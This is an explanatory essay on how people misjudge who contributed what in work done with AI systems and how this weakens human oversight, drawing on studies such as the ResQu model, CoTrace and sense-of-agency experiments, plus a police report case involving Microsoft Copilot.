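# Misjudging who did what in human-AI work, and how it weakens oversight

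## What overseeing joint work requires a person to know

People now write reports, code and policy advice together with AI systems, and somebody usually has to check the result before anyone relies on it. An overseer is a person responsible for checking, approving or stopping work in which an AI took part, including work they helped to make. Overseers seldom have time to verify everything, so they have to choose what to check, and an obvious guide is who produced which part. That guide can mislead them if there is a misattribution, which is a mismatch between what a party contributed to the work and what someone believes it contributed.

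For example, an analyst at a city council might have to report on staff shortages in local clinics. She works with a chatbot over twenty turns, setting the question and pasting in some figures. The chatbot proposes an outline, drafts most of the paragraphs and suggests that high rents explain the vacancies, which becomes the report's main argument. She rewords some passages, cuts others and adds two pages from experience. When she has to sign the report off a week later, it is all in one style, and nothing in it marks which claims came from the chatbot.

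Counting words would not help an overseer much in judging who did what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes one student who types every word of an essay although the AI proposed its thesis and restructured key paragraphs, and another who dictates every goal and constraint and uses the model as a typist. A word count would wrongly rank the first student's contribution above the second's.

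### Five meanings of "who did this?"

If a colleague asks who wrote the clinic report, the analyst can give several honest answers, because in everyday speech people use that question to ask about five different things.

Contribution is the difference a party's input made to the outcome. It is a matter of fact, but often hard to establish. How much the chatbot's remark about rents contributed depends on whether the analyst would have reached the same argument alone, and formal measures of contribution differ in how they treat such indirect influence.

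The analyst's feeling of having acted is a separate matter. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world, and adds that with automated systems this control can be illusory. Psychologists also distinguish the immediate feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, a considered answer about who caused what. Retyping a paragraph may well leave the analyst feeling that she made it. That feeling could itself matter for checking. Pagliari and colleagues review experiments in which people paid less attention to events outside their control, and others in which the brain activity that accompanies error monitoring weakened along with the sense of agency.

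People assign credit and blame after the work is done, and their judgments may not match what each party contributed. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) read a story in which an AI tells a person to make money and the person independently decides to hack banks. On average, they rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI's at 25. When the roles were reversed, participants again gave more of the blame to the party that did the hacking. People who agree on the facts can still disagree on credit. Kim and colleagues had two graduate students act as teaching assistants and review the same chat logs from a course assignment. The two saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student 0 while the other kept the original score of 100.

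Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, however much one contributed to it. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), an online experiment with 176 people, participants rated their ownership 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale when they wrote with AI suggestions. Some of that drop may come from the tasks, since participants wrote an email unaided and a proposal and a cover letter with help. A more telling comparison is within the AI-assisted tasks, where half the participants received suggestions matched to the style of their own earlier writing. They rated their ownership about 0.43 points higher than the other half did, even though their texts incorporated more of the AI's material, by five percentage points.

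The order of work may matter too. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of online mental health support, one user of the writing assistant wrote first, then revised with the system and called the result "50-50". Two others felt they had merely cleaned up the system's text. These are interview remarks from three people about how the work felt.

Formal responsibility falls on whoever the rules name, so the council will hold the analyst answerable for every claim in the report, including those she never thought about. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, describes a peer reviewer who submits a model's objections to a paper without being able to evaluate or defend them, yet remains officially responsible for a judgement that the AI largely shaped. Legislators rely on such roles. In Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, *Better together* explains, they expect human overseers of high-risk systems to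 be able to understand and respond to anomalies in the output. But appointing someone does not give them the knowledge the job needs. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

If the chatbot and the analyst make errors at different rates, knowing who contributed what helps her judge where the errors probably are. Felt agency, credit, ownership and responsibility become a problem for checking when she uses one of them to infer contribution, as in "this feels like mine, so I must have worked it out".

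### Two directions of error, two kinds of overseer

The analyst can mistake the chatbot's work for her own, or her own for the chatbot's. She may think she looked up a vacancy rate that the chatbot supplied in the sixth turn. Or she may have mentioned early on that she suspected rents, and now read the chatbot's paragraph about rents as independent support for her suspicion.

In a small study by Kim and colleagues, people revised their judgments of who did what in both directions. Ten people planned trips with an AI system and rated on five-point scales how much each party had contributed. They then studied an automatic analysis of their own chat log and rated again. For carrying out the task, they lowered their own share by 1.8 points on average and raised the AI's by 0.5. For shaping the goals, they raised their own share by 0.2 on average and lowered the AI's by 0.4.

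Individual ratings changed more than those last two averages suggest. Participants' ratings of the AI's part in shaping the goals moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down. If the analysis was right, some participants had given the AI too much credit for the goals and others too little. But a language model produced the analysis, and participants may have just shifted their ratings towards the scores on the screen.

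The analyst checks a report she helped to make. She remembers the process, though her memories may be wrong. Her director sees only the finished report and depends on what she discloses.

Someone who oversees work without taking part in it can be badly wrong about how it was done, as happened at a British police force. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a local safety advisory group a report supporting a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report cited a match against West Ham United that never took place. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable told MPs in December that the reference came from "social media scraping" and in January that it came from a Google search. He then wrote to confirm that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The committee concluded that nobody had told him about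 Copilot before he gave evidence in January and that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but it criticised his lack of curiosity.

In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the report, which appeared to have approval from the force's most senior level. Some of the report's material had bypassed the force's own intelligence staff. The Jewish Chronicle reported in *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for 'gross misconduct'* (2026) that the police watchdog has since opened a gross misconduct investigation into the former chief constable. The investigation is not a finding against him.

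People inside the force knew about Copilot, but those who had to rely on the report did not. This can be explained without a faulty memory or a false feeling of agency. Contributors may have reasons to keep quiet. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists were reluctant to discuss their use of AI with colleagues, who might take it for laziness or weak editorial rigour. Outsiders sometimes have the advantage of knowing the facts independently. Constantin (2026) recounts in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the consultancy withdrew a report on AI after several organisations said its claims about them were untrue.

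### Sensitivity and response criterion

An overseer may miss errors because she cannot tell faulty claims from sound ones, or because she can tell them apart quite well but objects too rarely. Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two failings. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

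Imagine three factory inspectors who each examine 100 faulty valves and 100 sound ones. Every valve gives an inspector some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for the faulty valves, and the inspector rejects a valve when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound valves, in units of their spread. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Let H be the proportion of faulty valves that the inspector rejects, FA the proportion of sound valves that the inspector rejects, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The usual formulas, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

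d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A positive c means that the inspector wants a lot of evidence before calling anything faulty.

| Inspector | Faulty valves rejected | Sound valves rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 50 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| Undiscerning | 69 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 1.0 | 0 |

The reluctant inspector finds fewer faults than the undiscerning one but is about twice as good at telling faulty valves from sound ones. A manager could help the reluctant inspector find more faults by asking them to be more suspicious. If the undiscerning inspector did the same, they would find more faults but also raise many more false alarms, so a better gauge would help them more.

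Misattribution could change either the analyst's criterion (c) or her sensitivity (d′). If she mistakes a passage for her own, she may read it as attentively as any other but want stronger evidence before she objects, which is a higher criterion. Or she may skim it and become less able to tell true claims from false ones, which is lower sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment on language models that oversee other models' work, poses similar rival hypotheses. A long and convincing record of working steps might lower d′, or it might push c towards rejection and raise false alarms on correct work.

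A claim that the analyst never examines is a separate case because she forms no impression of it. An experiment therefore has to record what people looked at as well as what they decided.

### What a false memory can cost

Suppose the clinic report contains 100 factual claims. The chatbot wrote 70, with an error rate of 10%, and the analyst wrote 30, with an error rate of 3%. The expected number of errors is 70 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.03 = 7.9. Assume for simplicity that checking a claim always reveals whether it is wrong.

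If the analyst checks all of the chatbot's claims and trusts the rest, she catches 7.0 errors. If she misremembers 40 of the chatbot's claims as her own, she checks only the other 30, catches 3.0 errors and misses 4.9.

| What the analyst does | Claims checked | Errors caught (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the chatbot's claims, with correct memory | 70 | 7.0 |
| Does the same, but takes 40 of the chatbot's claims for her own | 30 | 3.0 |
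| Does the same, but takes 20 of her own claims for the chatbot's | 90 | 7.6 |
| Draws 70 claims at random | 70 | 5.5 |
| Draws 30 claims at random | 30 | 2.4 |

The analyst catches 4.0 fewer errors because of the false memories, which is the number of misremembered claims multiplied by their error rate. If the chatbot were wrong only 3% of the time, the same 40 false memories would reduce the catch by 1.2 errors. Imperfect checking lowers these figures, but a gap remains. If each check exposed an error 84% of the time, the analyst would catch 5.9 errors with correct memory and 2.5 with the false memories.

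If she mistakes her own claims for the chatbot's, she spends extra time checking them, and she misses errors if time is short. If she can make only 70 checks and spreads them at random over the 90 claims she now suspects, she would catch about 5.9 errors on average.

All of this depends on how the analyst chooses what to check. Someone who checks every claim, or samples claims at random, loses nothing through misattribution, because beliefs about authorship don't affect which claims they check. But 30 random checks catch fewer errors than the analyst's 30 checks do, even with her 40 false memories. The problem is that she stops at 30, believing she has checked everything the machine wrote.

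A false belief about who did what does harm only under certain conditions. Researchers need to find out whether people systematically misjudge contributions when one partner is a machine, and whether those misjudgements change what people check. To answer the first question, they have to measure what each party contributed and compare it with what people believe, and *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that few studies of AI-assisted writing have examined both together. To answer the second, they have to change what people believe about who wrote a text while leaving its errors the same.

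## Measuring how much each party contributed

To show that people misjudge their contribution, a researcher needs a measure of it that does not depend on anyone's opinion. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed one for people who make decisions with an automated aid, such as an alarm or a classifier. The paper calls this quantity causal responsibility, but it measures contribution, not duty or blame.

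### Contribution as unpredictability

Someone who always does what the system recommends adds nothing to the decision, and an observer who knows the recommendation can predict the action perfectly. In the ResQu model, the person's contribution grows as the action becomes harder to predict from the recommendation.

The model expresses this through entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. For a variable X with possible values x:

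H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the observer knows another variable Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

Let X be the person's action and Y the system's output. The person's contribution is the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that the output leaves unresolved:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

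Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two variables taken together. (A later paper on the model misprints the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X).) A score of 0 means the output fully determines the action, and 1 means the action is independent of the output.

Suppose a system flags half of all items as faulty, and an inspector follows it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags the item. The inspector's decisions also split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so the inspector scores 47%. An inspector who follows the system 99% of the time scores about 8%. The score is therefore very different from the share of decisions in which the inspector departs from the system, which is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second.

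The measure also doesn't account for whether those departures are correct. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and three inspectors each overrule it on 10% of items, spread evenly over its two possible outputs. The first overrules it only when it is wrong and gets every item right. The second overrules it on random items and gets 82% right. The third overrules it only when it is right and gets 80% right. All three score 47%, while an inspector who ignored the system and tossed a coin for each item would score 100%.

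Competent people can also score low. If the inspector and the system would each classify every item correctly alone, they always agree, and the inspector scores 0. Douer and Meyer call the contribution *unique* because agreement never adds to it, however the person arrived at the answer.

The model can also predict how much a person ought to contribute, which means a person can contribute too much. Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational person who knows how good the system is and has some independent information. How much weight that person should give the system depends mainly on how its sensitivity (d′) compares with the person's. In one set of calculations, the person's ideal contribution fell below 20% once the system's d′ was more than twice the person's. If both were equally good, it was roughly 40–60%, but if both were equally poor, it was 60–80%, because a poor system provides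 little useful information.

### Sixty students and a better classifier

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested these predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle representing an item and had to accept or reject it. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the two ranges overlapped. A light above the rectangle turned red or green according to a classifier that was sometimes wrong. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. After each trial, they learned whether they had been right.

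The experimenters varied the overlap so that half the students had an easy task (d′ = 2.3) and half had a hard one (d′ = 1). Every student worked with a strong classifier, which was right on 87% of items, and a weak one, which was right on 69%. They did 100 trials with each, and the first 50 were mainly practice.

| Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Ideal contribution | Measured contribution | Best possible joint d′ | Actual joint d′ |
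|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The largest gap is in the second row. Students with the hard task and the strong classifier should have relied almost entirely on the light, but they contributed 46%. Their extra input made performance worse, since the joint d′ was 2.0 and the classifier's own was 2.3. At a neutral criterion, that is about 16 mistakes per 100 items, compared with about 13 for a student who always followed the light.

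Students with the easy task and the weak classifier also seem to have done worse than they would have alone, with a joint d′ of 2.1 against 2.3. That comparison is less certain because nobody in the experiment worked without a classifier. The students' d′ values, unlike the classifier's 2.3, describe how far the rectangles overlapped, so anyone who misjudged lengths slightly would have fallen short of them even without a misleading light.

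### When the system weighs errors differently

In a second experiment by Douer and Meyer, 30 students all did the hard task, with two classifiers of equal sensitivity (d′ = 2.3). One had the same criterion as before. The other had a criterion suited to a factory where missing a defect is worse than a false alarm. It flagged 99.6% of defective items, but also 65% of intact ones. Its green light was right 99% of the time and its red light only about half the time.

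An ideal student would contribute 12% with the matched classifier and 73% with the jumpy one, whose frequent red lights leave most of the judging to the person. The students contributed 43% and 85%. They correctly contributed more with the jumpy classifier, but with the matched one they again contributed far too much and reached a joint d′ of 2.0.

With the jumpy classifier, their joint d′ was 1.0, although 1.4 was possible. They could have done as well using the rectangles alone, so the highly sensitive classifier had added almost nothing. The students responded nearly ideally to red lights but trusted green ones too little, rejecting long rectangles even when a green light meant they were almost certainly acceptable.

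### Did the students know how much they contributed?

After working with each classifier, students rated on seven-point scales how much they had used the light, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer averaged the answers into a rating of the student's own contribution. Students with the hard task rated their contribution 4.3 with the weak classifier and 2.5 with the strong one, while their measured contributions were 77% and 46%. Across all six combinations in the two experiments, the average ratings and the measured contributions correlated at 0.94.

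This is good evidence that people can notice when they contribute more and when they contribute less. Douer and Meyer also conclude that participants judged their contribution "quite accurately", but the comparison cannot show this. A rating of 2.5 on an agreement scale has no percentage equivalent, so they normalised both sets of averages, rescaling them to common units. This removes any constant error. If every student had believed they contributed 20 percentage points more than they did, the normalised scores would have matched just as well.

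The second experiment had only two averages to compare. Any two pairs of numbers in the same order become identical when rescaled to the same mean and spread, or to the same range. The perfect match that Douer and Meyer report therefore shows only that students knew which classifier they had contributed more with.

The students also seem to have inferred their contribution from how good they thought the classifier was. In both experiments, their ratings were more closely tied to that judgment than to their measured contribution. This shortcut is sensible when people can easily tell how good the system is, and these students received the right answer after every trial. The analyst with the clinic report gets no such feedback. If she overestimates the chatbot, the same shortcut would lead her to underestimate her own part.

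Douer and Meyer blame the excessive contributions on overconfidence, because students gave their own impressions too much weight. But in the second experiment, students rated the matched classifier's ability at 5.9 out of 7 and their own at 4.1. They knew the classifier was better and still overruled it too often. Perhaps they underestimated the gap, or disliked leaving the whole job to the classifier.

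### One decision instead of many

The ResQu score is an average over many decisions, so it is hard to apply to a particular mistake. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the score to work in an Israeli dairy. A sensor there signals that a milk tank is empty, and an operator then starts an automatic wash. Roughly one signal in 4,000 is false, and washing a full tank ruins the milk. Operators estimated that, nine times out of ten, they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty.

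Even when an operator believes a tank is full, a signal that it isn't full is right 99.8% of the time. Washing a tank wrongly costs about 5,000 shekels, and inspecting one needlessly costs 750. Obeying the signal despite doubts therefore costs about 11 shekels on average, while inspecting the tank costs about 748. An ideal operator would always obey the signal, so their contribution is zero.

Douer and colleagues then told five employees about a case in which an operator obeyed a false signal and ruined some 2,000 litres of milk. The one control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, while the other four assigned a great deal. Five answers are anecdotal, as the researchers acknowledge. But the four may have had a point, because the shift manager in the story had filled the same tank half an hour earlier, and a quick call would have exposed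 the false signal. A long-run average does not reflect what the operator could have found out that morning.

For single past decisions, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two further measures. One concerns information. It compares three estimates of how likely it is that an item is a true signal: one from the system's output alone, one from the person's own observation alone, and one from both together. The person's share is:

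D(both, system) / [D(both, system) + D(both, person)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If the joint estimate is far from the system's and close to the person's, most of the useful information came from the person.

In their worked example, the probability of a signal is 72% given the system's output alone, 1% given the person's observation alone, and 8% given both. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so the person's share is 79%. The share is high, even though the system is more sensitive than the person, because the person happened to make a very informative observation.

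The other measure is how reasonable the chosen action was, given everything the person knew. It is 1 for the action with the best expected result and close to 0 for one that is clearly worse. In the example, the person's decision to dismiss the alarm scores 1, even though the item turned out to be a signal. Both measures assume the evidence is combined ideally, so the 79% describes the value of the person's evidence, whether or not they used it that way.

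### Tracing ideas through a conversation

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) extends the information-based approach from accept-or-reject decisions to text, such as a report on clinic staffing. It defines human contribution as φ = I(x,y) / I(y), where I(y) is how surprising the text y is under the model's probabilities, and I(x,y) is how much knowing the human's input x reduces that surprise. If a text carries 1,000 bits of surprise without the human's input and 700 with it, the human contributed 30%.

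This works for a single text, but it treats everything a person types as that person's own. If the chatbot suggests high rents in the sixth turn and the analyst types "build the argument around rents" in the seventh, the idea counts as hers.

Kim and colleagues built a program called CoTrace to follow such influences through a conversation. It relies on language models for most of its judgements and works in four stages:

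1. It splits every message into single actions, such as asking, constraining or drafting, and links them to the outcomes that the conversation is meant to produce. It labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither.
2. It lists the requirements for each outcome. A requirement is a condition that the finished work either meets or fails, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. CoTrace records who created, revised or deleted it.
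3. It searches for earlier actions on related subjects and judges whether each had a direct influence on the requirement, an indirect one or none. It scores the strength of the influence from 1 to 5.
4. It adds up the scores for each party and role.

In symbols, the contribution of party p in role ρ to requirement r is:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r), summed over all actions a by party p in role ρ

I(a → r) is the influence score of action a on requirement r. Suppose the analyst asks why city-centre clinics struggle to hire, which prompts the chatbot to propose that the clinic report should attribute vacancies to high rents. If the question scores 2 and the proposal scores 5, the chatbot has 5 of the 7 points for shaping that requirement, or 71%. The percentage would change if the designers scored direct and indirect influence differently.

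### What 638 conversations contained

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, users did 75–89% of the goal-shaping and models did 11–26%, while models did 96–99% of the execution. This supports the common impression that people set the goals and models carry them out.

Models rarely set the overall aim, but they created 33% of the individual requirements in writing tasks, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. They often added technical constraints and checks that users seldom specify. So users are usually right when they say they decided what the work was for, but much less likely to be right when they say they decided what went into it. The conversations involved models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so the shares may differ for current models.

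Requirements that users created sometimes depended on the model too. Kim and colleagues looked closely at 30 of them and found that 18 followed something the assistant had supplied, such as a draft in which the user noticed a gap. Such a requirement could be credited to the user alone or partly to the assistant, depending on whether prompting a user's idea counts as a contribution.

As with ResQu, a larger contribution is not necessarily better. In simulated collaborations between language models, the number of requirements a session produced was practically uncorrelated with the quality of the result.

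One of CoTrace's developers checked samples of its output by hand and accepted 92–97% of the labels. The main patterns also held when the team corrupted up to 30% of the labels at random, but this is a mild test because real errors can be biased in one direction. Six of the nine faulty influence labels in the hand-checked sample credited the wrong party.

CoTrace's percentages also depend on which language model acts as the judge. GPT-5.2 traced 37% of requirements to the assistant, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77%. When users were ranked by how much they had shaped their conversations, two larger alternatives gave results fairly similar to GPT-5.2's, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. CoTrace's rankings are therefore more dependable than its percentages, as with the students' ratings of themselves.

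### What people made of their own traces

The ten trip planners lowered their rating of their own execution by 1.8 points after studying a CoTrace analysis, and nine said it helped them notice things they had been unaware of. This suggests that people overrate their part in carrying out a task, but the small sample and the AI judge are reasons for caution. The participants also all used AI often and were planning a trip, a familiar kind of task. No comparison group saw a deliberately wrong trace, which would have shown how far people accept any trace they are given.

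Some of the drop may also come from a new understanding of the word "execution", rather than a change in what people remembered doing. The survey gave "determining where to go or not to go" as an example of executing the goal, whereas CoTrace counts drafting text and supplying information as execution. Someone who picked restaurants from the chatbot's list could truthfully claim a large part in execution under the survey's example and almost none under CoTrace's definition. One participant complained that the tool missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items".

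The study with two teaching assistants found smaller shifts. Each assistant used a five-point scale to rate how heavily two students had relied on AI, first from the raw logs and then with CoTrace. Three of the four ratings changed, each by one point. The assistants first rated one student 1 and 3, then agreed on 2, but their ratings of the other student moved further apart, from 5 and 4 to 5 and 3. Neither assistant changed a grade.

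### What each party would have done alone

ResQu measures how far a person's actions depart from the system's output, and CoTrace measures who introduced or prompted a requirement. Determining whether a party improved the result requires comparing it with what would have happened without that party.

If we assume a neutral criterion throughout, a student with the hard task and the strong classifier would get about 69 items in 100 right alone, and the classifier alone would get 87. Together they got about 84. Adding the classifier therefore raised the student's score by 15, while adding the student lowered the classifier's by 3. By ResQu, however, the student contributed 46%.

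The counterfactual contributions of a person and an AI rarely add up to the total value of their joint work. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's information on its own from its marginal value, which is what it adds to the information a person already has. A system that helps a novice may add almost nothing for an expert who already has the same information.

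The opposite can also happen. The paper describes a hypothetical disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. If one raises the alarm and the other isn't consulted, the probability of disease is under 7%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both raise it and their errors are independent, the probability is about 83%. Treatment would then depend on both alarms, so the doctor and the AI could each be credited with the entire benefit.

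Game theorists use the Shapley value to make such claims add up. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) explains it as the average of what a participant adds to every possible group of the others. With two parties, it is the average of what one party adds to nothing and what it adds to the other party. This requires someone to define "nothing". In the factory, it could mean tossing a coin, which gets 50 items in 100 right, or accepting every item, which gets 60 right because 60% of the items are intact.

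| With neither party | Student's Shapley value | Classifier's Shapley value | Student's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin (50 right) | 8 | 26 | 24% |
| Accept everything (60 right) | 3 | 21 | 13% |

The student's share nearly halves although nobody has behaved differently. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a similar choice in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. Researchers can compare an action with random behaviour, a fixed reference policy, or what the same policy typically does. For the analyst, the comparison could be with no analyst, an average colleague, or herself on an ordinary day.

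Simple counterfactuals also fail when either party alone would have been enough. Suppose the analyst and the chatbot both spot the same wrong vacancy rate. Either would have caught it without the other, so by this test neither made a difference. An older model that Douer and Meyer discuss gives each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that party's action decisive. Here N is 1, because each party's action becomes decisive if the other misses the error, so each receives 1/2.

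It is also hard to find out what would have happened if one party had contributed differently. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses structural causal models, which are sets of equations that state how each variable depends on others. These equations let one change a party's input and recalculate the outcome, but nobody has them for a twenty-turn conversation about clinics. Someone could give the chatbot the original question again and let it write the report unaided, but the analyst cannot redo her work in the same way because she cannot forget what she has read. Researchers would have to randomly assign other analysts to work with or without the chatbot, and they would learn the average effect but not what this analyst would have written.

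*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a proposal for disclosing AI use in information theory, advises against percentages and favours a description of who did what. A percentage has no stable meaning unless it is clear what it measures. For example, a mathematician may reformulate a problem so that an AI can prove a lemma, which makes the rest of the mathematician's proof possible.

Such a description would help the analyst more than any of the scores. A high ResQu score could come from careless overruling, and a counterfactual gain describes the report as a whole. To decide which claims to check, she needs to know where each one came from. CoTrace comes closest to that, but it traces requirements, and knowing where the requirement to include vacancy rates came from would not tell her who supplied the figures.

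## How the feeling of having acted arises and how automation alters it

The analyst with the clinic report has no record of where each claim came from, so she may rely on whether a passage feels like her own work. Psychologists have two main explanations of how that feeling arises, and they differ on how easily a machine's work could come to feel like one's own.

### Prediction or inference

In the comparator account, the feeling of having acted is a by-product of how the brain controls movement. When someone presses a key, the brain sends a command to the muscles and also uses it to predict what the person will see, hear and feel. It then compares this prediction with the signals from the senses. A match makes the person feel that she caused the event, and a mismatch weakens that feeling. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, connect the same process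 to people's inability to tickle themselves, because the brain has already predicted the touch.

The account works well for control over one's own body, but Wen and colleagues think it is usually insufficient for control over outside events. A partly automated car seldom moves exactly as the driver predicts, yet people can still feel strongly in control as long as they reach their goal.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer from circumstances whether they caused an event. *Vicarious Agency*, by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, summarises his theory of apparent mental causation. According to the theory, people feel that they willed an event when a thought about it comes just before it (priority), the thought fits the event (consistency), and no other cause is conspicuous (exclusivity). They can feel this even if the thought didn't cause the event.

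Work with a chatbot often meets the first two conditions. The analyst wonders whether rents matter, and then a paragraph about rents appears. The chatbot is an obvious alternative cause, which should weaken her feeling that she produced the argument, but she may forget its role while she rewords the paragraph. The theory also allows for the opposite error, as when people who helped someone else to communicate believed that words they had produced themselves came from that person.

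The two accounts are compatible. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes a growing view that the brain combines bodily signals with outside cues and gives more weight to whichever are more reliable.

### Some control over another person's arms

To test whether a fitting thought is enough to produce the feeling of having acted, Wegner and colleagues had students stand in front of a mirror in a smock, with their own arms hidden at their sides. A helper behind each student reached forward through the sleeves and followed 26 recorded instructions, such as waving with the right hand or making the OK sign. Sixteen students heard the instructions through headphones and 17 heard nothing. Afterwards, the students rated on a seven-point scale how much control they had felt over the arms and how far they had consciously willed the movements.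 The average was 3.00 for those who heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who didn't.

Two more experiments tested the conditions in the theory. In the second experiment, 137 students gave an average rating of 2.46 when the instructions matched the movements, 1.77 when they did not, and 1.74 when there were no instructions, so hearing a voice was not enough to raise the rating. In the third, students who heard each instruction three seconds before the helper did gave an average of 2.55. Those who heard it three seconds after the helper gave an average of 1.71, about the same as with no instructions.

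The students had no causal role, so any control they felt was an illusion. The illusion was weak, since their average ratings stayed below the midpoint of the scale even with matching instructions. The students gave their ratings afterwards, and some may have tried to please the experimenters, although nobody in the first experiment could state its purpose.

Wegner and colleagues therefore also measured a bodily response. After the movements, the helper snapped a rubber band against one wrist, and the students who had heard matching instructions showed a stronger skin response. Such a response is hard to fake, but it was almost uncorrelated with the students' ratings of control (r = 0.05). It may reflect empathy with the helper's arms rather than a feeling of control.

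### Measuring the feeling through time

People think before they give a rating, so ratings measure their judgement of agency better than their feeling of it. To measure the feeling indirectly, many researchers use intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its effect. Researchers commonly measure binding in two ways.

In the Libet clock method, participants watch a hand that circles a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and report where it was when something happened. Wen and colleagues describe four blocks of trials:

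1. Participants press a key whenever they like, nothing follows, and they report the time of the press.
2. They hear a tone that they did not cause and report its time.
3. They press the key, a tone follows 250 milliseconds later, and they report the time of the press.
4. They do the same but report the time of the tone.

The difference between the first and third blocks shows how far the perceived time of the press has shifted towards the tone, and the difference between the second and fourth shows the tone's shift towards the press. In *Social Transmission of Experience of Agency*, 64 participants placed the press 66 ms later on average, and the tone 105 ms earlier. Shifts of that size would make a 250 ms gap seem like 79 ms.

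With interval estimation, participants say how many milliseconds passed between the two events. This is quicker, but it doesn't show which event's perceived time has shifted. It also needs a comparison, such as an interval that the participant did not start, and the choice of comparison strongly affects the result.

### When a system takes over part of the task

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used interval estimation in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched a plane follow its route. When another aircraft blocked the way, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. In the least automated condition, the participant did all three. As automation increased, the system took over the choice,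 then the setting, and finally the button press, leaving the participant only to watch.

A message reported success or failure 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the command took effect. Participants estimated this delay on every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. The estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each step that the system took over. Berberian and colleagues interpreted the longer estimates as weaker binding.

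The ratings are good evidence that people notice when a system visibly takes over parts of their work. The time estimates are harder to interpret. Automation had no significant effect on them at the shortest delay, 750 ms. Yet *Common Intentional Binding Effects across Diverse Sensory Modalities in Touch-free Voluntary Actions* reports binding at 250 ms but not at 550 or 850 ms. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the right delay depends on the task. Alternatively, people with less to do may pay more attention to time passing and so judge the delay to be longer.

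For each participant, Berberian and colleagues also correlated the estimates with the ratings across the four levels of automation, and found an average correlation of −0.84. But any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four points, so this result doesn't show that both measure the same experience.

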